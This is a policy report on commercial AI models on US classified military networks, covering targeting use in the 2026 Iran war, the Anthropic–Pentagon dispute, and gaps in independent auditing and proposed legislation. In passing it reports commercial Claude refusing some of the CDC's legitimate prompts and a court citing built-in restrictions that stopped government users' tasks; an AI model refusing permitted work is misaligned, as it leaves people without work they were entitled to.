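# Independent audits and closed-session reporting for AI on classified networks

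## How AI is used on classified networks and why outsiders cannot see it

Governments keep secret military and intelligence information on computer networks that have no ordinary link to the public internet. Since 2024, US agencies have run commercial AI models on some of these networks. The models are closely related to the chatbots that office workers use to summarise documents and write code. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used them in the work leading up to air strikes. Very few people can observe this use. Anyone checking it would need permission to enter the network, enough technical knowledge to judge what they found, and independence from the officials whose systems they were examining.

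### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The United States classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security. The levels are confidential (damage), secret (serious damage), and top secret (exceptionally grave damage). In this report, a classified network is a government network approved for secret or top secret information and separated from the public internet. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, uses SIPRNet for secret traffic and shares JWICS, the top secret network, with the intelligence agencies. The Department also grades cloud computing by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive unclassified work, 6 is for information up to secret, and officials use 7 for systems above that.

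To use a classified network, a person needs a clearance, an official finding that the government may trust them with information up to a given level. Before granting one, investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, which can take months. Companies need clearances too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting before it received a top secret facility clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

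A security clearance alone gives access to very little, because the need-to-know rule limits cleared people to the information their task requires. An analyst with a top secret clearance who studies North Korean shipping, for example, would not have access to the files on a raid in Venezuela. The most tightly controlled material is held in special access programmes, each with its own access list and stricter controls than its classification level alone would require. An examiner with the right clearance and the right terminal could therefore still be unable to open the target list that an AI system helped to draw up.

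### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

The lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department has produced an unusually detailed public description of how AI is used on classified networks, because the two sides agreed on most of the technical facts. Agencies first got access to Claude through Palantir, a defence software company, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* of March 2026. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers that can work on top secret documents.

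Anthropic trains the model and delivers it to the Department or to a prime contractor. The model then runs on computers already approved for secret work. These may be servers in a government building or, more often for large models, a closed section of a commercial cloud. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* names Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as suppliers of this computing. Before anyone uses the model in operations, the cloud provider and the Department test its security and its answers. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the results with a baseline and with what people produce. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations.

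After delivery, the model does not learn from use, and Anthropic cannot remotely alter it or switch it off. The company cannot patch it like ordinary software either. Each update is a newly trained model that replaces the old one and goes through the tests again. Because a delivered model does not change, it will behave next year much as it does now, and an auditor can ask it the same questions again, provided the Department has kept the version that was running on the day in question.

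The logs stay with the government, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users type. A safeguard in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything. Safeguards in the commercial product can sometimes intervene during a conversation. Limits on use were set by contract. The Department's version of the usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (attacks in which a machine picks the target and strikes it without a person deciding). Anthropic had no technical way to detect violations. These arrangements are specific to Anthropic, and other developers may have negotiated more or less access to information about how their models are used.

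### Whose models, and for what

In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their systems on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, gives the official purpose as "lawful operational use". TechSpot adds Oracle to the list. The agreements do not show that the systems are running. Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft had long worked in classified settings, so it was unclear how much the new agreements changed. A sworn statement of June 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, is a better guide to what works now. According to The American Bazaar, he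 counted four models as currently able to support national security uses, including Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

The Department is moving away from Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other suppliers. However, Judge Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

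AI on classified networks does work ranging from clerical tasks to recommending targets for lethal force. The Washington Times (2025) reported at the launch of Claude Gov that Anthropic expected customers to use it for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning. The usage policy permits offensive cyber operations, so the parties also had hacking in mind. Other systems help organise weapons maintenance and supply lines. Among the systems that recommend targets, the public knows most about one.

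### Maven and the pace of targeting

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines intelligence and operational data so that military staff can find, assess and assign targets. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. It predates current language models by years. The military used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In early tests the system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those results are a poor guide to the system today, but they show how far performance can drop when conditions change.

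During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, the Maven system with Grok inside it helped the American military send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, according to passages of Stanley's statement quoted by Common Dreams and others. That is about 21 targets an hour, or roughly one every three minutes for four days.

Staff work in parallel, so they may have spent longer on each target than that three-minute average. Five teams sharing the load around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and twenty teams nearly an hour. Some of the targets may also have been on lists drawn up long before the war. Nobody can tell from the published figure whether the human decision was a real check or only a signature. That would require the number of teams and the time each one spent, and the Department holds those records. The pace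 was even faster on the opening day, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Just Security, or one every 86 seconds or less. Just Security describes this as ten times what staff could process before Maven.

Stanley had a reason to make Grok sound important, because he was telling a court why xAI's work mattered to national security. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued the company over gas turbines at its data centres. Press accounts differ on whether he credited the 2,000 targets to Grok or to Maven as a whole. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* attributes the figure to Maven and notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. TechSpot reports that Claude was used in the same war, so it is unclear which model contributed to which strikes. In Just Security's view, no one can definitively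 conclude that AI made the tempo possible, although commanders have claimed that the tools let them act faster.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet do such work reliably. The Department held that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage, or to compel it to supply the models under the Defense Production Act. Judge Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since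 one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the designation, and the Department soon contracted with OpenAI to replace Claude on classified networks. OpenAI has said it obtained similar assurances on oversight and rights. The Department also wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

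The courts have split because the government used two statutes. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under the first, a defence procurement law, as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the Department could treat this as a security risk whether or not the company acted with malice.

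By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The court relied instead on the company's influence through training and possible updates.

The second ruling has more practical effect. It lets the Department keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though other agencies can still buy it, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing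 is likely. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

### Why the ordinary checks fail

When a public chatbot fails, the news usually gets out without official action. A user posts a screenshot, a researcher reproduces the fault, a reporter calls the company, and the company checks its logs. Users of classified networks are soldiers, officials and contractors, who could go to prison for posting a screenshot of a secret prompt. People hit by a military strike don't know that software was involved.

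Researchers can study the commercial version of a model, but the military version may behave differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. Claude Gov has different safeguards. Only some findings about the public model therefore apply to the military one, and outsiders cannot tell which.

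Journalists have uncovered some of this use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how closely the military works with AI companies, based on contract records that The Intercept had to sue to get. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The figure of 2,000 targets surfaced in a case about air pollution from gas turbines. None of this amounts to regular access, and the public is relying on luck when it learns about targeting software from such a case.

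Developers would be the natural people to notice a fault, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts. Asking how a model is being used is also risky for a developer. One of the Department's complaints was that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Lin found that the record did not show what worried the executive, which may only have been whether the model could do the job. The judge also found that Amodei had told the Department the company had no objection. Other suppliers will have noticed the complaint, and a firm that wants to keep its contract has a reason not to ask how its model performed.

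Members of Congress can receive classified information without a background investigation because of their office. Their aides cannot, and few aides have both a clearance and the training to scrutinise an error rate. Congress closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. A member may therefore hear the Department's experts in a secure room without an adviser who can judge whether the test they describe was hard. Both defence bills now before Congress would require the Department to record AI incidents, but someone would still need the expertise to interpret the records.

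### Audit, testing, monitoring and investigation

People use the words testing, monitoring, investigation and audit loosely, but the differences matter for deciding who does what. Testing means running a system on chosen inputs, usually before deployment, to measure how well and how safely it performs. Monitoring means continuously collecting information about the system while people use it, to notice faults and changes. An investigation reconstructs one particular event, such as a mistaken strike, to establish what happened and who or what was responsible. In an audit, someone independent of the operators selects the evidence and checks whether the system, its records and the people running it meet set requirements.

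The court record describes testing before each deployment of Claude Gov and limited monitoring through the risk scores. The Department and its contractors control both.

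## Who checks US military AI now, and what Congress has proposed

Several bodies can question how the Department of Defense tests and monitors its AI. The Department has an office for responsible AI, a senior review for autonomous weapons, a test office that reports on whether weapons work, and an inspector general. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress, can examine most of what the Department does. Developers have a few rights under their contracts. GAO comes closest to being an independent auditor, meaning a cleared technical examiner who does not depend on the commanders or officials under examination for appointment, pay or continued employment. But GAO's powers are weakest in intelligence matters, which already account for much of the classified use of AI.

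### The Responsible AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads on AI for the whole Department. The CDAO has to both speed up the adoption of AI and oversee its responsible use, and these tasks can conflict. Until August 2025 the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense. The CDAO now reports one level lower, to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's October 2026 study *Artificial Intelligence*.

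"Responsible AI" is the Department's term for putting into practice the AI ethics principles it adopted in February 2020. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 pieces of work. The CDAO writes guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO study, said the Department had put the tenets in a memo and signalled that people should follow them, but had not issued them as an instruction (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, republished by KJZZ).

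In 2023 the Department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, which is responsible for this work, but it had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during the current reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were incomplete. A working council, where the services and agencies are supposed to sort out shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division's few staff were busy with guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Officials from four parts of the Department said closer collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse a second time, Military Times reported.

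Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then redefined responsible AI to include using models free from "usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. The Department had fallen out with Anthropic over such constraints. The strategy also required the CDAO to align existing AI policy with it. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

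A three-person division can write guidance and answer questions, but it could not work out why a target-ranking system listed a particular building, and nobody has given it that job.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

Besides staffing, GAO examined how individual projects were applying the tenets. It surveyed ten parts of the Department, including military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO kept its project descriptions current to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

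Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. All ten, however, had taken at least one step on the governance tenet, and nine had set up or begun setting up oversight bodies in their guidance. Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage, so a few of the missing requirements may be added later.

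Ten projects are a very small sample of the Department's AI uses, which it had counted at 378 by February 2026 and which officials thought were more numerous. If GAO had drawn its ten at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. GAO picked the cases, so the uncertainty is greater than that range implies, and GAO cautioned that its results cannot be used to estimate how common these gaps are across the Department.

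The GAO survey shows that the gaps exist. Four years after the memorandum, officials on at least four projects considered their own projects' requirements out of line with it, and they had little reason to make those projects look worse than they were. But GAO asked about paperwork and plans and did not test the AI systems, so the survey doesn't measure how often the systems go wrong. The answers also predate the January 2026 strategy and the war with Iran, and conditions may have improved or worsened since.

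### The review of autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers come from the Department's policy and weapons-buying leadership and from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the directive does not clearly define. Some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

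The review is a substantial check on autonomous drones, but it doesn't cover Maven, because a person formally approves each target there. It also doesn't cover a language model that summarises intelligence or drafts a list of targets. Most of the AI on classified networks is therefore outside the one review process that the Department has made mandatory for autonomy.

Where the directive does apply, the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon. The Department does not publish a list of weapons that have passed review. The fiscal 2025 defence law requires it to report to Congress each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

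### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The president appoints the director, the Senate confirms them, and they report to the Secretary and to Congress. A large weapons programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported whether the weapon worked in realistic tests. The director also has a legal right to the Department's test records.

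These powers are stronger than the Responsible AI office's, but they suit weapons programmes much better than chatbots. The bar on full production applies to large purchases that move through fixed stages, whereas a language model is supplied under a cloud contract and may be out of use some months later. The director can also place smaller programmes under oversight, but this takes staff.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called some of its functions redundant in his memo. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress may not approve that cut, and one bill now before it would give the office more AI work.

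### The inspector general

An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog and reports to both the agency head and Congress. The Department's inspector general can choose what to audit, see the Department's records and subpoena documents from contractors, and the office's staff hold security clearances. In principle, this office is the best placed to visit a command centre and ask how officers used an AI system on a given day.

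However, the Inspector General Act puts the defence inspector general under the Secretary's authority in five areas, including sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. In these areas the Secretary can forbid the inspector general to start or finish an audit, after deciding that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The inspector general must then tell the armed services committees and other committees of Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary has another 30 days to give them reasons.

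A target list is an operational plan, and a model that reads intercepted messages is handling intelligence. The power to stop an audit therefore covers much of the AI that most needs one. The duty to tell Congress discourages use of that power, because members would know that an audit had been stopped and could demand to know why, though they could not restart it under the Act.

The Secretary may never need to use the power if the inspector general fears being fired. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge found in September 2025 that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The office has still investigated the Department's leadership, finishing an inquiry under an acting head into Hegseth's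 use of the messaging app Signal to share strike plans.

The inspector general's office has done modest work on AI by comparison. In early 2025 it published an evaluation of the CDAO's office that made two recommendations. By then, its staff had verified that the CDAO had carried out one, and the CDAO had agreed to act on the other. The evaluation covered how the CDAO's office governs and buys AI. Evaluating a working system in the field would be a different kind of job.

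### GAO's powers and limits

GAO is part of the legislative branch, so no one at the Department can dismiss its auditors or cut their pay. It has staff with security clearances and regularly writes classified versions of its reports. Agencies must give it records, and the head of GAO can sue an agency that refuses.

GAO cannot use that right to sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally keeps GAO away from intelligence collection, analysis and "analytical techniques". An AI model that sorts satellite images or translates intercepts comes close to the definition of an analytical technique. The National Security Agency is an intelligence agency, so GAO would have trouble reviewing its use of Anthropic's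 Mythos.

GAO also cannot order the Department to act. In its October study it recommended a charter for the working council and action on the division's staffing. The Department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. The Department has also been slow to act on older recommendations. GAO had asked it to define who belongs to its AI workforce and to set a timeline for identifying them. The Department produced a plan in August 2024 with dates running to March 2027, but as of September 2025 it had sent no further information, according to GAO. In April 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Department was not prepared to share what it had learned from buying AI.

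The Department has acted on some of GAO's recommendations. After an earlier review, it built the principles of GAO's AI accountability framework into its 2023 AI strategy, and GAO marked that recommendation as met. The October study advised Congress to consider ordering the Department to carry out the earlier AI recommendations that remained open, apparently because GAO no longer thought recommendations alone were enough.

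### What developers can check

A developer that sells to the Department can write limits into the contract and ask for its own staff to take part in the work. OpenAI said that under its February 2026 agreement, cleared company engineers and safety researchers would stay involved. Such staff may notice faults that soldiers would miss, because they know how the model normally behaves.

A supplier's cleared employees are still a poor substitute for an auditor. They see only what the customer's need-to-know rules allow, and secrecy law stops them from telling uncleared colleagues what they saw. Their employer also wants the contract renewed. Contract limits have become harder to get since the January 2026 strategy, and the D.C. Circuit has held that the Department may treat a supplier's built-in restrictions as a security risk. A company negotiating today would have to weigh that ruling before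 asking for any right to inspect.

### The 2024 framework and the fiscal 2026 law

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, and an accompanying framework on governance and risk management set rules for AI in classified work. The framework banned some uses, such as removing a person from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the AI in realistic conditions and have someone who had not built the system evaluate it. They also had to inventory these uses every year. Agencies were responsible for all of this themselves, and the evaluator could be another office in the same agency.

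The framework's status has been uncertain since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the memorandum and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under that order. The Department's 2026 strategy also conflicts with the framework on usage limits. The framework is an unreliable check because it is a presidential policy that the president can drop without asking Congress, and no outside body can make an agency follow it.

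Trump signed the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, on 18 December 2025. Section 1533 requires the Department to set up a team, led by the CDAO, to assess its AI models. The team was due by June 2026, and a common method of assessment is due by June 2027. The team has until January 2028 to assess the Department's major AI systems. Another provision created a steering committee on the longer-term direction of AI. These duties bind the Department now and would survive a change of president.

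Congress has already ordered a form of AI assessment and assigned it to the officer responsible for spreading AI through the Department. Developers replace their models so often that much of the AI now on classified networks could be out of use before the 2028 deadline.

### The two defence bills

Each chamber has its own version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill. Both would create a system for recording AI failures.

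The House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill would set up a programme to find, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across development, testing, purchase, deployment and use, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or seriously degrades a mission. The Secretary would designate an official to run the programme. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), said the programme would be the first of its kind and would protect people who make disclosures, but that other details were vague. In the House Armed Services Committee's May draft, the programme was section 1501, and section 1512 was a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

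The Senate bill, S. 4784, is more detailed about the weapons. It would write the existing review under Directive 3000.09 into law, the Arms Control Association reported. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of its target selection data and logic, which would be useful to any future auditor. The operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. A repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, meaning events that caused no serious harm but could have. The bill would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, while telling the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

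The full Senate has never debated the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*), but on 14 July Democrats blocked the start of debate over Iran and the bill's overall cost. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees the House as friendlier to industry and the Senate as more willing to impose reporting requirements, and even to limit officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

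### The separate bills

Much of the Senate text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. They are the senior Democrats on the defence appropriations subcommittee and the Armed Services Committee, respectively. The bill proposes reviews before development and before fielding, stricter human oversight for riskier systems, a ban on warrantless tracking of people in the United States, and annual reports to Congress through 2037. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted most of it into the defence bill. The resulting text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

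The Senate text also includes much of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reported that the committee adopted the bill's main measure in June, which requires commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, has been with the Armed Services Committee since 2 June. It would require senior officials' approval for "high-consequence" uses of AI, such as lethal targeting and cyber operations, and notice to Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. It would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the Senate defence bill would not. Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as an amendment to the defence bill. A critic quoted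 by Responsible Statecraft called it misleading to suggest that the legislation would "prohibit" military use of AI. That seems fair, since senior officials could approve most of the uses it covers.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would bar autonomous weapons from killing without appropriate human judgment and supervision, keep AI out of nuclear launches, and limit its use for spying on people in the United States. Senator Adam Schiff also has a proposal. It appears to be the Democratic bill, described by MeriTalk, that would protect staff who report misuse of AI or safety problems and give them confidential and anonymous channels. None of these bills has become law as a separate measure.

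### Would any of them create an outside auditor?

None of these provisions would give a cleared examiner outside the Department the power to inspect its AI records. Under the House bill, the Secretary, who has ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", would choose the person running the incident programme. That may be good enough for fixing software faults, where everyone wants the same thing, but it is a weak arrangement when the incident is a strike that killed the wrong people.

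The Coons-Reed bill has a similar problem. The under secretary for research and engineering would be responsible for its reviews, but the CDAO, who pushes AI adoption, has reported to that under secretary since August 2025. The Department's own general counsel would do the legal review, its privacy director would do the privacy assessments, and the bill's AI working group would also be internal. The bill's best safeguard is its reliance on the operational test office, whose director can report separately to Congress, though that office has lost half its staff.

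Gillibrand's bill would involve Congress earlier than the other bills would, by notifying it of some uses of AI. But a committee that received a notice would have no examiners of its own to check those uses. It would have to ask GAO, which faces limits on intelligence matters. A confidential channel for whistleblowers would also help, but someone with the authority to investigate would have to receive the reports.

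There are good reasons to keep the Department's internal testing offices and fund them properly. Their staff already have clearances and know the systems, and commanders may speak more freely to them than to a visitor from Congress. An outside body would take time to build, and both would be short of staff in the meantime. But with only internal checks, it is unclear who would notice if those offices stopped doing their job, as the working council did for much of a year.

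### What could pass, and when

On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package that would combine the defence bill with a measure to keep the government open past 11 December. He said the text might come out that weekend. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that much was still unsettled, including a Democratic proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran. An AI incident system has a reasonable chance of surviving in some form, since both chambers' texts contain one. Its details could change substantially because negotiators are working from a bill the House has passed and a committee draft that the Senate never amended.

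If the package fails, all these bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress and have pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Reed and Coons would normally chair the two panels on which they are now the senior Democrats. In September, Reed, Coons and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Pentagon that agencies seemed to have put speed ahead of "effective governance".

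The new majority could hold hearings and ask GAO for further studies without the president's agreement. A law creating an outside auditor would need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Congress also funds the operational test office, so it could reject the proposed cut to the office's budget.

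## Placing auditors outside the chain of command

Congress could create an outside auditor in several forms, and governments have already tried most of them on other secret work, such as surveillance and nuclear weapons production. Their experience shows that a legally independent auditor can lose its independence in practice within a year or two. To judge how independent an auditor really is, it helps to know who appoints them, who can remove them, who sets their budget, who controls their clearance, and whom they report to directly.

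### How officials can weaken an auditor

Whoever appoints auditors can choose a friend or leave the post empty, which attracts less attention. They can also change how members are chosen. For more than 30 years, local groups nominated their own representatives to the Hanford Advisory Board, a citizens' panel on the clean-up of a former plutonium site in Washington state. The Energy Department ended that arrangement and sent 25 applications to the White House, which was to pick 20 members, Cary reports in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The panel only gives advice, but officials could do the same to an auditing board.

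A president can quickly weaken an oversight body by dismissing its members. The Trump administration dismissed seven of the eight members of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which checks the science behind the Energy Department's plans for radioactive waste, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *Trump expels all but one member of nuclear waste oversight board*. Congress has often tried to protect board members by allowing dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty. But in emergency orders during 2025, the Supreme Court let the president remove protected members of several boards while their lawsuits continued. Such a clause may therefore not protect a new auditor inside the executive branch.

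A budget cut can do nearly as much damage, as the operational test office found when it lost half its staff. An auditor paid by the study is weaker still, because the customer can stop ordering studies.

Control over clearances is the least visible of these powers. Officials can suspend an auditor's clearance, take months to approve it, or rule that the auditor has no need to know about a particular programme. The auditor keeps the job but cannot do the work. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, US courts have generally declined to second-guess clearance decisions, so an auditor who sued would have little chance of winning.

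If an audit's findings pass through the office under examination, its officials can soften or delay them. Section 221 of the new Senate defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784*, for example, would write into law a science and technology board of up to 50 eminent members. The under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the Department's chief AI officer, would supply the board's staff and pass its reports to the Secretary. Members would need their appointments renewed every year and would work "in response to taskings". Under these terms, the board could not serve as an auditor, though it may give good advice.

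### The nuclear safety board

The closest American precedent for a cleared technical auditor is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. During the Cold War, the government shielded nuclear weapons plants from outside oversight to maximise production, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Congress created the board in 1988 to monitor the plants from outside the Energy Department, which runs them.

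The president appoints the five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. The board has about 110 staff, roughly 65% of them in technical posts, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Resident inspectors work at five of the ten sites and write weekly reports, which the board publishes. The board also investigates practices that could harm people but have not yet done so, including near misses. By law, the Energy Department and its contractors must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information.

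The board cannot fine anyone or halt an operation. Its main tool is the formal recommendation, which it publishes for comment. The Energy Secretary must accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part, and prepare a plan for any part accepted. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation and the board stands by it, the Secretary must make a final decision and explain it to the public and Congress. The latest recommendation, from January 2024, concerned the transport of radioactive material at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The board had found that the site was not analysing accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

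This system depends on the board having members, and it has not had all five since 2017. It lacked its quorum of three from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025. Each of the two remaining members had waited more than a year for confirmation, and one took office nearly two years into a five-year term. Congress had inadvertently made the shortage worse. After outside assessors blamed the board's poor performance on feuding members in 2018, the fiscal 2020 defence law barred members from staying past the end of their terms unless they were needed to preserve a quorum. Because the board had already lost its quorum, acting chairman Thomas Summers had to leave in October 2025, and Patricia Lee became the only member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

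One member can keep the staff working but cannot issue recommendations or hold hearings. GAO noted that after a year without a quorum, the board could in effect offer only non-binding advice. By November 2026, the White House had still not nominated enough members to restore the quorum.

The board has not been short of money. Its budget was $42 million in fiscal 2025, and both the White House and the House of Representatives wanted to increase it, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog’s future*. Summers took this as a sign that the administration supported the board. Energy Department officials had told GAO that the vacancies did not affect their day-to-day dealings with the board.

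Those dealings then deteriorated quickly. The board must by law tell Congress every six months which requests for information the Energy Secretary has denied. Summers (2025) reported no denials in July 2025, and Lee (2026) reported delays but no formal denials in January 2026. On 10 March senior Energy Department officials issued a memorandum on dealing with the board, and the field office at the Nevada nuclear site began citing it to refuse information, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). In an April letter to the Energy Secretary, Lee asked the department to grant the board's requests or have the Secretary formally deny them, as the statute provides.

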